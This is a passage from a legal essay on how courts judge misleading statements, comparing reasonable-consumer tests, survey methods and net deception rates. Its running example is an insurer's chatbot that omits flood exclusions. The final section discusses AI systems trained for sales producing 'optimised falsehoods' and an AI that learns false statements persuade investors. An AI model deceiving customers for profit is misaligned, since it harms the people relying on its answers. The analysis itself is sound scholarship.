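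The Court of Justice held in November 2024 that the definition of the average consumer already allowed for limited knowledge and cognitive biases, meaning predictable errors of judgment. A "reasonably well-informed" consumer knows what any consumer can be presumed to know, but not the details of the particular transaction. A "reasonably observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases. Showing that a practice might trigger a bias is not enough, however. It must also be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice would materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour.

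Offering a loan and insurance together is therefore not automatically unfair, but the Court said that it might be misleading and left the decision to the Italian judges. The commentary *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the circumstances the Court mentioned were not only psychological. People who apply for loans usually need the money, the contracts were complicated, and customers had little time to decide. Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a "very cautious adaptation" and expect courts in different countries to disagree about what it takes to establish a distortion.

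Article 5 of the Directive has a separate rule for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, judges use the average member of that group as the standard instead of the average consumer. Otherwise, a trader is not liable for a practice that would mislead only someone "very credulous or naïve".

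Some scholars cited by Hinrichs and De Hert object that anyone can be vulnerable in the wrong circumstances, especially online, where companies can detect people's weaknesses or even create them. The Court did not take up this argument. But it counted a borrower's need for money among the circumstances, which gave national judges a way to protect people in a weak position without first assigning them to a vulnerable group.

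### Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law

Section 18 prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, "or is likely to mislead or deceive". "Likely" here means only a real chance, which looks easier to prove than the probability California requires. Separate statutes with very similar wording cover financial products, so the insurer would face one of those instead of section 18.

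For decades, judges of Australia's Federal Court asked whether an advertisement would mislead a "significant" number of people or, later, a "not insignificant" number. Justice Finkelstein objected that he could not see why a statement should be misleading if it fooled 7,000 people but not if it fooled 70. In 2020, appeal judges abandoned both phrases because nothing in the statute required them to estimate a proportion.

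That left open what to do when reasonable people differ. Pearce shows that the High Court has sometimes described a single hypothetical consumer and sometimes the ordinary and reasonable members of the audience. In *Self Care*, it criticised a lower court for considering what some reasonable consumers knew instead of deciding what the hypothetical consumer knew, but it also referred to a representative "member (or members)".

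The choice of listener mattered in a 2022 appeal by Mayfair, a company that had promoted promissory notes as an alternative to bank deposits. Mayfair had aimed the promotion at people who had at least A$2.5 million in net assets, A$250,000 in income, or A$500,000 to invest. It argued that a representative investor from this group would know that the notes were riskier than a deposit. The court replied that the audience also included ordinary and reasonable people with no knowledge or experience of financial products, and that the promotion would have misled them.

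Pearce says that the court probably used the wrong test, though he represented Mayfair and is not neutral. But the decision is hard to reconcile with *Self Care*. It also shows how severe a test that ignores intent can be. Mayfair's lawyers had checked the promotional material before the company used it, and the penalties still totalled A$30 million.

### Where the verdicts could differ

The insurer's answer could count as misleading under all four versions if most policyholders would take the list as complete. The outcome is less certain if they are divided.

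| Version | Model listener | How widespread the mistake must be | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | A reasonable policyholder | A significant minority of reasonable consumers | Deceptive if a significant minority would reasonably take the list as complete |
| California | A reasonable policyholder, who may be trusting | Probably a significant portion of reasonable consumers | Probably the same, with more room to argue about numbers |
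| European Union | The average consumer | No count; the judge decides the typical reaction | Misleading if the average consumer would typically take the list as complete and therefore go without flood cover |
| Australia (the equivalent of section 18 for financial products) | One or more ordinary and reasonable policyholders | No count; a real chance of misleading them | Depends on whether the court assumes that ordinary policyholders know that floods are a special case |

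Suppose one policyholder in six would think the list was complete and the other five would recognise the two items as examples. The FTC could well treat the one in six as a significant minority, if their reading was reasonable. A European judge might decide that the average consumer is one of the other five. An Australian judge who followed the Mayfair decision could find against the insurer because some ordinary and reasonable people would be misled. One who followed *Self Care* would first decide whether the hypothetical policyholder knew about floods, and might then clear the insurer.

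The insurer's argument about common knowledge would also be harder to make in Europe. After *Compass Banca*, a court may presume that the homeowner knows what every consumer knows, perhaps including that some home policies exclude floods, but not that she knows what her own policy excludes.

The verdicts could also differ if only elderly customers misunderstood the answer. California law would give them special treatment if the insurer had targeted them, and the FTC takes a similar approach. The European rule on vulnerable groups does not require targeting, so an insurer that could have foreseen the misunderstanding, perhaps because older customers kept making the same mistake, might be liable in Europe for an answer that was lawful in the United States.

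### Whose understanding is it?

The losing party in a case under this test may suspect that the judge applied their own reaction rather than a reasonable listener's. Lavie argued on appeal that the trial judge had relied on her own intuition about the commercials instead of viewing them as a reasonable consumer would. Justice Finkelstein had a related worry. To create one representative of a very diverse audience, a judge has to choose that person's education, job and command of the language, which he thought "nigh on impossible".

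Judges often disagree about how the public would understand an advertisement, which suggests that they can't reliably tell. Pearce counts the judges' votes in several cases, from the trial to the last appeal. They divided evenly over whether a manufacturer misled people by stamping "AUSTRALIA" on tools made mostly abroad, and again over whether coffee plungers that resembled a well-known brand were misleading. Five judges found TPG's internet advertisements misleading and four did not.

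Pearce admits that this way of counting is artificial, partly because the arguments usually become more focused when a case is appealed. The votes in the three Australian cases are also weak evidence that judges misread the public, since an advertisement that divides nine judges might divide consumers in the same way. A direct test would show judges and consumers the same advertisement, ask the judges to predict how the consumers would understand it, and compare the predictions with the consumers' answers.

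One reply is that the word "reasonable" sets a standard of care, so the model listener is not meant to be an accurate portrait of the public. The federal judge in *Haskell v. Time* (1994), which Kline followed, took this view. He reasoned that California's statute sets a standard of reasonable care for advertisers and so, by implication, for consumers. *Who is the average consumer?* similarly argues that judges applying European law are really deciding how much protection consumers should have, which no study of consumer behaviour can settle.

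On this view, a judge who says that a reasonable homeowner would have checked her policy means that homeowners ought to check, and that the insurer should not have to bear the cost if they don't. The judge is not predicting what homeowners do, and many of them surely never check.

This is a good answer to the charge of bad guesswork, but judges still disagree about how much care people should take to protect themselves. In a 1982 Australian case about imitation furniture, Chief Justice Gibbs said that the law did not protect people who failed to look after their own interests. Justice Murphy, dissenting, thought that it protected careless and gullible buyers too. The U.S. Supreme Court had said in 1937 that "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious". Gergen addresses the same question when he complains that American deceit law lets swindlers blame foolish victims.

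A judge also cannot use a standard of care to determine what the chatbot's words conveyed. Before deciding whether the homeowner should have checked for a flood exclusion, the judge has to know whether the answer gave her the impression that there was none. Klass argues that laws against false statements adopt everyday rules of interpretation, much as marriage law has traditionally adopted religious ones. Any fluent speaker knows the everyday rules, so a judge can probably work out what a partial answer to a general question implies. This argument is less convincing when the meaning depends on specialised knowledge, such as what buyers of wrinkle cream know about Botox.

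The argument is easier to resolve if judges treat what the audience probably understood as a question of fact, and decide separately which misunderstandings the speaker should have to prevent. Judges' own impressions are some evidence of what the audience understood, and polls may be better evidence. In *Chern*, the court assumed that people take "per annum" to refer to a year of 365 days, but only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". How much carelessness to forgive in the audience is a matter of policy, and judges ought to defend their view openly instead of attributing it to the public.

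Pearce would have juries decide the whole question of whether an advertisement is misleading. He argues that the answer is largely a matter of impression, and that losing parties would accept a jury's impression more readily than a judge's. Jury verdicts are also harder to appeal, which could save money. Appeals can take years; the High Court decided *Self Care*, for example, almost four years after the trial ended. In one case a judge suggested using a jury, but dropped the idea when both sides opposed it.

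A jury would be a sensible choice to judge the insurer's answer, since many jurors would have home insurance themselves, but it would represent Mayfair's wealthy investors less well. It would also do little about the uncertainty Pearce complains of, because jurors do not give reasons. An insurer that lost would learn that its answer was misleading, but not whether it needed to mention floods, list every exclusion or just add "for example".

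## Tests that measure what the audience came to believe

An actual-effect test relies on evidence of what people believed instead of the judge's impression of the audience. A homeowner who sues her insurer for deceit has to prove what she herself believed and did. A competitor that sues over the same words as false advertising usually has to prove what customers in general believed, which requires a survey.

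### One deceived customer

Under the Restatement's definition of deceit, which Klass quotes, a victim can recover a loss "caused to him by his justifiable reliance upon the misrepresentation". The homeowner would have to prove that the chatbot's answer made her think floods were covered, that she dropped her plan to buy separate cover because of this belief, and that she lost money as a result. Her reliance would count even if nobody else had misread the answer, as long as the court thought it justifiable. She would lose if she had already decided that flood cover cost too much, even if thousands of other customers had misread the answer.

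Her best evidence would be records from before the flood. Perhaps she half completed an application for flood cover on Monday, questioned the chatbot on Tuesday and abandoned the application that evening. Her own testimony is weaker, because she now has a claim to win and could also be honestly mistaken. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, warns that survey respondents often cannot identify where their impressions came from. The same must be true of witnesses. Ever since she bought the house, the homeowner may have assumed that she had flood cover.

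No court can find out what she would have believed if the chatbot had answered differently. A researcher can estimate how the insurer's answer affects people's beliefs by recruiting several hundred people and showing some of them that answer and others a different one. Diamond and colleagues add that a party picks its own witnesses, need not explain how it chose them, and talks to them about the case before they testify. A survey expert, by contrast, reports the answers of many people who were chosen by a stated method and asked the same questions.

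### When a court expects a survey

The homeowner could not sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, however strong her evidence. Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2018) explains that the Supreme Court's 2014 *Lexmark* decision lets plaintiffs sue only if the advertising has harmed their commercial interests, which excludes consumers. A company that sells separate flood policies might qualify if it could show that it lost customers because of the insurer's words. The company was not itself deceived, and its loss depends on other people's beliefs, so it has to prove what those people believed.

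If the complaint concerns an implied claim, courts insist on a survey most often under tests of actual effect, although presumptions excuse some plaintiffs from providing one. Several courts have gone further and held the lack of a survey against a plaintiff. A federal court in California said in 1998 that a plaintiff who could afford a survey and did not run one invited the inference that the results would have been unfavourable.

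The FTC has more freedom to rely on its own reading of an advertisement. In the 1980s Kraft was losing customers to cheaper imitation cheese slices, and it responded by advertising that each of its slices contained five ounces of milk. The commercials showed milk pouring into a glass and mentioned the calcium that children's bones need. Kraft did use five ounces of milk per slice, but about 30 per cent of the calcium was lost in processing, and most imitation slices had roughly as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC studied the advertisements and found two false implied claims: that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and that it had more than imitation slices. It noted, among other things, that the word "so" joined the sentence about milk to the sentence about calcium.

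Kraft objected that five commissioners could not know what shoppers inferred. It argued that shoppers' education, surroundings and experience of the product affect what they see in an advertisement, and that the commissioners already knew which claims to look for because they had read the complaint. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). Judge Flaum wrote that implied claims range from the obvious to the barely discernible, and that the FTC needs no survey for those that are "reasonably clear from the face of the advertisement".

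He conceded, though, that commentators had made a compelling case for routinely using outside evidence. Kraft's point about the complaint is the hardest to answer, since anyone who has been told what to look for will probably find it. Survey respondents who know nothing of the dispute don't have that problem, and the FTC seems to agree that they provide better evidence. Andrews and Maronick (1995) quote a 1984 decision in which the FTC said that for widely distributed advertisements it preferred survey evidence of what consumers actually thought.

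European judges need surveys least. *Gut Springenheide* (Court of Justice, 1998) concerned eggs labelled "six-grain", although the six cereals made up only 60 per cent of the hens' feed. A German appeal court decided that the label would mislead a significant proportion of consumers, and the company complained that the court had reached this decision without expert evidence. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to establish what consumers actually expected and, if so, what percentage of consumers was enough.

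The Court of Justice answered that judges should work from the presumed expectations of the average consumer. It had decided such cases without a poll, and national courts should generally be able to do the same. A court that has "particular difficulty" may order a poll or an expert's report as guidance, and national law determines what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban. The Court repeated its advice about polls in *Case C-220/98*, a dispute over a product's name. A European judge could therefore read a poll in which a third of homeowners misunderstood the insurer and still conclude that the average consumer would not misunderstand it.

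### Designing the survey

Suppose the insurer prints the homeowner's question and the chatbot's answer in an advertisement. A company that sells flood policies sues and hires a survey expert.

She begins by defining the population, which is everyone whose beliefs matter to the case. Here that is homeowners who hold this kind of policy or might buy one. A survey of the wrong people can be worthless. In a dispute over software that police departments use for digital evidence, the expert should have surveyed potential buyers but instead questioned people who used photographs in police work and had no say in the purchase.

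The expert then has to find such people without revealing what she is testing. In a case between two drug companies, a survey first asked doctors whether they prescribed certain drugs and then asked what came to mind when they heard the letters "XL". The court found that the first question had prompted the doctors to name a product, when they might otherwise have thought of "long acting". Similarly, asking homeowners whether they had ever considered flood insurance would make them think about floods before they saw the advertisement, so the expert could ask about several kinds of insurance instead. Neither the respondents nor any interviewers should know who is paying for the survey.

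The next decision is what stimulus to show respondents. It has to include the question "Am I covered for water damage?" as well as the answer, because the question makes the two-item list look complete.

A second group, the control group, sees the same advertisement with "Floods are not covered" added. Diamond and colleagues advise making the two versions as alike as possible apart from the feature in dispute. A computer assigns each respondent to a group at random, so that on average the groups differ only in what they see. An expert who recruits shoppers in a mall, rather than selecting homeowners at random, can still assign them to groups at random. The comparison between the groups will be sound, but she will have more trouble showing that the shoppers represent all homeowners.

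Both groups then answer the same questions, usually from general to specific. An open question such as "What does this advertisement tell you about the policy?" gives few hints, but people leave out things that seem obvious to them. A closed question offers a list of answers, and the list can suggest ideas people didn't already have. When researchers asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 62 per cent picked "to think for themselves" from five options, but only 5 per cent gave that answer without a list.

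The closed question in *Vidal Sassoon v. Bristol-Myers* (1981) shows how badly a list of answer choices can skew a survey. A shampoo commercial reported high ratings from tests with more than 900 women. A competitor said this implied that each woman had compared several brands, when each had tried only one. The survey asked how many "different brands" from the commercial each woman had tried, and offered the choices one, two, three, four, and five or more. Ninety-five per cent of those who answered chose two or more. Four of the five choices were for more than one brand, and Diamond and colleagues note that the words "different brands" also suggested more than one.

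A better question about the insurer would be, "Does the advertisement say or imply that the policy covers damage from a river overflowing, that it does not cover it, or neither?" The order of the choices should vary between respondents, because people reading a list tend to favour the first item. The question mentions a river because many people would also say that a burst pipe "floods" the kitchen, and anyone who thought of that would be right to say that the policy covers flooding. When survey researchers asked people how many days a week they ate butter, the answers fell sharply once the question added that margarine did not count. Testing the questionnaire on 25 to 75 people first would expose most such problems.

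The expert also has to decide how to handle people with no opinion. Many will guess if asked a direct question, because they want to be helpful. Offering "don't know" as a choice typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 per cent, though some of them have an opinion and are avoiding further questions. If the expert first asks people whether they have an opinion and questions only those who say they do, she will probably undercount the people who were misled.

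Finally, someone has to code the open answers, which means turning them into numbers. One homeowner might write "covers floods", another "covers water damage", and a third "everything to do with water". The first is clearly mistaken, but the second has only repeated the question. Academic researchers usually have several people code the answers without knowing the study's purpose, then check that the coders agree. Experts in lawsuits often skip these steps for simple answers, since the other side and the judge can read the originals.

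Judges sometimes read survey answers for themselves. When Coca-Cola sued Tropicana over an orange juice commercial in 1982, its expert reported that 43 per cent of respondents thought the commercial portrayed the juice as fresh-squeezed. The trial judge read the answers and counted no more than 15 per cent. The appeal court reversed his decision on other grounds, but the gap between the two counts shows how much a survey's result can depend on how the answers are coded.

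### The net deception rate

Suppose the expert questions 300 homeowners in each group. Of those who see the original advertisement, 102, or 34 per cent, say that the policy covers river floods. So do 39, or 13 per cent, of those who see the version with the exclusion. Some of these 39 were guessing, some did not read carefully, and some were so sure that home insurance covers floods that one sentence did not change their minds. Presumably the first group contained similar people. The net deception rate leaves them out:

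34% − 13% = 21 percentage points

Another 600 homeowners would give slightly different figures, so the expert should also report a margin of error. She multiplies each group's share by one minus that share (0.34 × 0.66 and 0.13 × 0.87), divides each result by 300, the size of each group, and takes the square root of their sum to get a standard error of about 3.35 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval around the 21-point difference runs from about 14.4 to 27.6 points. If she repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.

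Suppose the judge looks for a net rate of roughly 15 to 20 per cent, which is a rule of thumb because the Lanham Act sets no figure. The outcome depends on whether the judge applies that threshold to the estimate or to the whole interval.

| What the judge requires | Result with 300 people per group | Size of group needed if the shares stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate of at least 15 points | Met | Already enough |
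| An estimate of at least 20 points | Met by one point | Already enough |
| The whole interval at or above 15 points | Narrowly missed, at 14.4 | About 361 |
| The whole interval at or above 20 points | Clearly missed | About 13,000 |

The estimate is the better guide in a civil case, where the plaintiff usually has to show only that something is more likely than not. Requiring the whole interval to exceed 20 points would demand a larger survey than any competitor could afford. But given the interval, the judge should be wary of treating 21 as safely above 20. The interval also accounts only for chance differences in who took part. If the expert recruited unusually careless readers or asked a confusing question, the true figure could lie well outside it.

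Subtracting the control group's rate can change a case. In *CytoSport v. Vital Pharmaceuticals* (2009), a trademark dispute, 51.9 per cent of the test group confused the two products, but so did 26.5 per cent of the control group, leaving a net rate of 25.4 per cent. About half of the apparent confusion had nothing to do with the feature in dispute. A survey without a control group cannot separate such confusion from confusion the feature caused, and judges have become less willing to accept one. A Nebraska court said in 1992 that it had to discount such a study significantly, and a Colorado court excluded one in 2021.

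A survey can sometimes use control questions instead of a control group. To defend its trademark in Teflon, DuPont had to show that people saw the word as a brand and not as the common name for a kind of product. Its survey asked respondents whether each of a series of names was a brand name or a common name. Sixty-eight per cent called Teflon a brand. That was close to the 75 per cent for Jell-O, which certainly was a brand, and far above the 13 per cent for aspirin, which was not. Respondents evidently understood the distinction, and DuPont kept the trademark.

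Control groups also address much of the complaint about leading questions, because if both groups get the same suggestive question, the suggestion alone cannot explain a difference between their answers. But if the question is so suggestive that nearly everyone in both groups gives the same answer, the difference will be small no matter how misleading the advertisement is.

The survey would even help the homeowner a little with her deceit claim. Of every 34 people who saw the original wording and thought that floods were covered, about 13 would probably have thought so even if they had seen the exclusion. Its omission accounts for the other 21, about 62 per cent, so it more likely than not explains any one customer's mistake. A judge would still learn more from her abandoned application.

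### Compared with what?

All of this depends on the control. Craswell (1997) named the difficulty in the title of his article on control advertisements in deception cases, *Compared to What?* The usual advice is to remove the misleading material and change nothing else. But the complaint about the insurer is that it left something out, so there is nothing to remove. The expert has to choose what the insurer should have published instead, and that is partly a legal question.

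Suppose she adds a third group of homeowners, who see an advertisement with the insurer's name and no mention of water damage, and 28 per cent of them think a standard policy covers river floods. Compared with this group, the original advertisement raised the share who were mistaken by only 6 points, from 28 to 34 per cent. The other 15 points of the 21-point net rate come from people who were already mistaken and whom the sentence about floods would have corrected.

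The insurer would say that it is responsible for only the 6 points, since a company does not deceive people by failing to correct what they already believe. The competitor would reply that the advertisement raised the question of water damage and answered it incompletely, which falsely confirmed people's existing mistake. Both arguments have some force. The plain advertisement is the fairer comparison if the law forbids causing false beliefs, but the version with the exclusion is fairer if the law requires anyone who answers a question to answer it fully.

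The FTC's policy on omissions falls between the two, because it requires a seller to include what people need to avoid being misled but not everything that would help them. A judge applying it would want both figures. Diamond and colleagues accept that some cases call for more than one control group, though they want to identify which part of an advertisement caused the effect.

A control can also be too weak. If the expert only added "for example" to the answer and many people still thought that floods were covered, the two groups would answer similarly, and the original would look harmless. In a 1995 trademark case, the court noticed that the control product was arguably a worse infringement than the one in dispute. A control that corrects one mistake may also cause another. Some homeowners who read "Floods are not covered" might conclude that the policy excludes burst pipes that flood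 a room. The expert should ask about burst pipes too, because a control that replaces one false belief with another is little better than the original.

### From belief to decision

Even a sound net rate shows only what people believed. The legal test also depends on whether the belief was material, which surveys measure less reliably. The FTC relied on surveys in which 71 per cent of respondents called calcium an extremely or very important reason for buying Kraft's slices. Kraft replied with a survey in which only 1.7 per cent said they would stop buying the slices if they learned how much calcium processing removed.

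Kraft's question was closer to the legal one, which is whether the exaggeration affects people's choices, not whether they care about calcium. But it asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they often do badly. The Seventh Circuit preferred other evidence. Expert witnesses agreed that shoppers would rather have all the calcium in five ounces of milk than 70 per cent of it, and sales rose during the campaign even though Kraft's slices cost about 40 per cent more than imitations. Kraft had also kept running the advertisements despite warnings from a television network, its advertising agency and a consumer group. One executive had advised against changing the wording because the business was growing for the first time in four years.

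Experts now often approach the question indirectly, through conjoint analysis. They show people sets of products that differ in several features, ask which they would buy, and calculate from many such choices how much each feature is worth. For example, homeowners might choose between insurance policies with different prices, excesses and kinds of cover, and an expert could estimate from their choices what they would pay for flood cover. In class actions over false advertising, this can help to put a value on the false claim.

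The result depends heavily on which features the expert includes. In a case against Honda, the trial judge rejected a survey that had cut the list of car features from 33 to four, because a short list makes each remaining feature look more valuable. The appeal court ruled that the choice of features was a matter to consider when weighing the survey, not a reason to exclude it.

### Who can afford the evidence

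A survey can be a cheap way to learn what many people think. In a mass lawsuit in Alabama in the 1980s, the parties wrote a joint questionnaire and had neutral interviewers administer it instead of questioning 10,000 plaintiffs individually. This saved a great deal of time and money. But a survey is expensive for anyone whose own loss is small. A flood insurer might pay to survey two groups of 300 people to protect its market, while a customer who overpaid slightly for a policy would not. Competitors also often need a quick decision, because they are asking a court to stop a campaign that is already running.

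Letting judges or regulators decide clear cases by reading the advertisement reduces this problem, which is a good reason for the result in *Kraft*. The California court that drew inferences from a missing survey made an exception for plaintiffs who could not afford one. Neither solution helps a plaintiff who has little money and a claim that is far from obvious.

A party that can afford several surveys can also choose which result to present. Its lawyers may have one expert test a questionnaire privately, then pass on what they learned to another expert, who testifies. Some commentators believe that lawyers must disclose such tests, but the rules are less clear when the testifying expert has heard about them only indirectly. A judge who sees a net rate of 21 points may not know whether earlier versions of the survey produced 8 and 12. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring both sides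 to agree on the population, the control and the questions before anyone collects answers. Diamond and colleagues already suggest that judges bring opposing experts together before trial to identify what they dispute.

### Where to set the threshold

There is no mathematical reason why 15 per cent should be enough and 14 should not. Justice Finkelstein's objection to counting how many people a statement misleads applies here too. A percentage also doesn't measure how much harm a false belief can do. If one homeowner in ten wrongly believes that she has flood cover, the losses could be ruinous, while a third of shoppers could misjudge the calcium in a slice of cheese without much harm. The percentage also depends on choices that honest experts make differently, such as which control to use. The same advertisement produced 6 points against one imaginary control and 21 against another.

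The usual defence of a threshold is that some people will misread anything. If a handful of mistakes made an advertisement unlawful, companies would stop publishing useful facts, and Kraft argued that they would turn to vague "feel good" advertising instead. This is a good argument for requiring more than a few mistaken people, but it applies mainly to the raw share, the 34 per cent. Subtracting the control group's rate already removes much of the guessing and careless reading, so a court has less reason to demand a high net rate than a high raw one. A judge who borrows a percentage from an older case should check whether it was raw or net.

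The other defence is predictability, because a company that knows the threshold can test an advertisement before publishing it and change the wording if the result is too high. That works only if everyone measures in the same way, and at present a company can pass its own test but fail its opponent's. Judge Flaum complained that advertisers and the FTC "go round and round" about survey methods and urged the agency to adopt a consistent position, which would help companies more than a fixed percentage would.

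European law leaves the percentage to national courts, which avoids false precision but makes it harder for companies to plan. A better compromise would be to start from a figure such as 15 per cent and let the judge adjust it, with reasons, according to how much harm the mistake does and how easily the speaker could have prevented it. The insurer would then have trouble defending even a net rate of 10 points, because a family can lose its home through the mistake and four words would correct it.

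## Whose intent counts when an AI system speaks

A survey can measure what homeowners understood from the insurer's answer even if nobody knows who wrote it, but an intent test needs a speaker whose state of mind a court can examine. The forgetful copywriter was such a speaker. Suppose instead that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, wrote the sentence about burst pipes and leaking appliances just after the homeowner typed her question. Suppose also that nobody at the insurer read it until she made her claim.

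A court could look for intent in the developer that trained the model, the insurer that deployed it, the user who typed the prompt, or the model itself. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Where an offence requires knowledge, a court therefore has to find that knowledge in a person or a company.

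Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues pointed out in *Truthful AI* (2021) that penalties for lying often depend on intent to deceive, and that it is unclear how to apply them to falsehoods that software generates. Companies lie less partly because employees can be personally liable for their lies. That restraint weakens when an AI system takes over an employee's conversations with customers.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine*

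Singapore's highest court considered whose knowledge counts when software acts without supervision in a contract dispute between B2C2 and Quoine. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's platform. Mr Boonen, who designed B2C2's trading software, had set it to offer ether at about 10 bitcoins each if the platform ever had too few orders to supply a normal price. In April 2017 a failure in Quoine's systems left too few orders and also led the platform to buy ether automatically for two other customers at B2C2's price, which was far above the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued.

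Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. In Singapore, a mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until the computers had made them.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer, Mr Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Such a program generally does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the judges worked backwards from the trades to his state of mind.

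Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that a programmer would have to predict the future to know about a mistake that nobody had yet made. The court replied that it was enough if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept such an offer, and was trying to profit from that, even if he did not foresee the particular mistake. The court also extended the relevant period from the time of programming up to the time of the contract. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake later could leave the program running to exploit it.

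B2C2 won. Mr Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect the company if something unexpected happened, and had not thought in any detail about who might accept it. The morning after the trades, he sent Quoine an urgent email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The court thought someone who had designed his software to exploit such a failure would not have reacted that way.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances as the trades took place. He wrote that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

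Under the majority's reasoning, the homeowner would have to show only that someone at the insurer knew the chatbot gave partial lists to customers who would take them as complete, not that anyone foresaw her conversation. Complaints that arrived after the launch would count too. Lord Mance's approach goes further. Under it, a court would ask what a claims handler would have thought on reading the conversation as it happened. This is a poor test for deceit because it would treat the insurer as dishonest based on knowledge that nobody had, though it may be a fair way to decide whether a company can keep a windfall.

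The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses non-deterministic ones. A language model often words its answer differently each time, but this variation is probably not the main difficulty. Even if a developer made the model give exactly the same answer every time, the developer would not have chosen that answer. Mr Boonen chose the figure of 10 himself, but nobody chose the sentence about burst pipes, so a court has to look at the choices people made around that sentence.

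### What the developer and the deployer chose

Evans and colleagues describe an AI system that selects whichever statements seem likely to sell a product. If truth is not among the criteria, the system may select falsehoods, and they warn that training it this way could produce "optimised falsehoods" without the developer's knowledge. A developer that rewards a model for every policy renewal wants renewals, which is a lawful aim. But if its testers report that the model gets many of them by leaving out exclusions, and the developer releases it anyway, it is practically certain that some people will be misled, even if the developer does not want them to be.

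The developer of a general-purpose model may never have heard of the insurer. The Law Commission describes supply chains in which one company collects data, another trains a model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular job), and another builds the software around it. Each might know only part of the reason the answer was misleading. Courts already disagree about whether to combine what several employees of one company know, and combining the knowledge of several companies, perhaps in different countries, would be harder to justify.

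The insurer is closer to the homeowner and has probably given the model written instructions. An instruction such as "Don't raise exclusions unless the customer asks" would be as damaging as the manager's email about leaving floods out. An instruction to be brief and friendly would be very weak evidence of intent, even if it had the same effect.

The insurer's knowledge can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose it launches the chatbot in January after careful testing, receives 40 complaints about flood answers by March, and still has changed nothing by June. A customer misled in January is the victim of an honest mistake. By June the insurer has at least noticed a substantial risk and carried on, which is reckless if it has no good reason to wait. Its position would be stronger if the complaints came from 40 of several million users and it was working on a correction.

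The Law Commission considers a harder case under English criminal law, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors without human checks and the system learns that false statements are more persuasive. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement in order to induce someone to invest. The company did not know about any particular statement, so a prosecutor would have to prove recklessness by showing that the company was aware of a risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The Commission thinks this may be difficult, because the company may not have foreseen the risk or may have thought it very unlikely.

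The difficulty seems smaller for ordinary errors than the Commission suggests. In its own paper, the Commission says that AI models "routinely" produce false information, and a company that let one write to investors could hardly claim to be unaware of that. The harder issue would be whether taking the risk was reasonable. But knowing that a system makes occasional errors is different from knowing that it has learned to make profitable ones. A company that discovered a pattern of errors likely to attract investors would find its conduct much harder to justify than one whose system's errors were sometimes favourable to it and sometimes unfavourable.

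Civil courts in England would face similar problems. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos that clarifies how the law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that deceit by chatbot requires the developer or user to have intended the false output, or been reckless about whether it was true, and also to have intended someone to believe it. "User" here presumably includes a business that uses a chatbot to answer its customers.

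The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the statement is not binding but expects it to influence judges. The statement also leaves open the first step of the claim, which is whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf. No English authority settles this, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. The Taskforce thinks a company is more likely to be responsible if it presents the chatbot as communicating for it, which describes the insurer well. The Law Commission assumes in its example about investors that an AI system can make such a statement.

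### The user who writes the prompt

The homeowner was a user who asked an honest question and was misled by the answer. A user's intent matters more when he passes the output on to someone else. A swindler who asks a model for a convincing prospectus and sends it to investors has the same state of mind as one who writes it himself. The Taskforce compares the developer in such cases to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for a stabbing. It would make an exception if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer should have prevented the misuse.

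Users who believe what a model tells them are harder to judge. The Law Commission mentions lawyers who have cited cases that an AI system invented. A lawyer who thinks the cases are real is not lying about them, but by filing the document he implies that he has checked it, and he knows whether he has. American deceit law can already reach a speaker who falsely implies that he has checked, as it does the surveyor who vouches for a roof he never inspected. The same would apply to an insurance broker who pastes the chatbot's answer into an email to a client and adds "I've looked into this for you".

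A user can also cause the misleading answer by accident. If the homeowner had typed, "Give me two examples of what I'm covered for", nobody could fairly blame the model for giving two. A court that wants to infer anyone's intent from an answer therefore needs to see the whole conversation, including any instructions from the insurer that the homeowner could not see.

### Could the model itself intend to deceive?

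The Law Commission treats it as generally accepted that AI models do not understand the world or their tasks as people do. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, found less agreement. Some philosophers argue that language models have the right kind of connection with the world to hold beliefs or intentions. Others reply that the models have learned only patterns in the form of language.

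A functional definition avoids this argument by describing belief and intention in terms of behaviour. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not itself hold. In this account, a system believes something if it acts as though that thing were true and would act differently if it had observed the opposite. It intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for choosing an action. This is the case if another action would have served the system just as well had the effect been certain to happen anyway.

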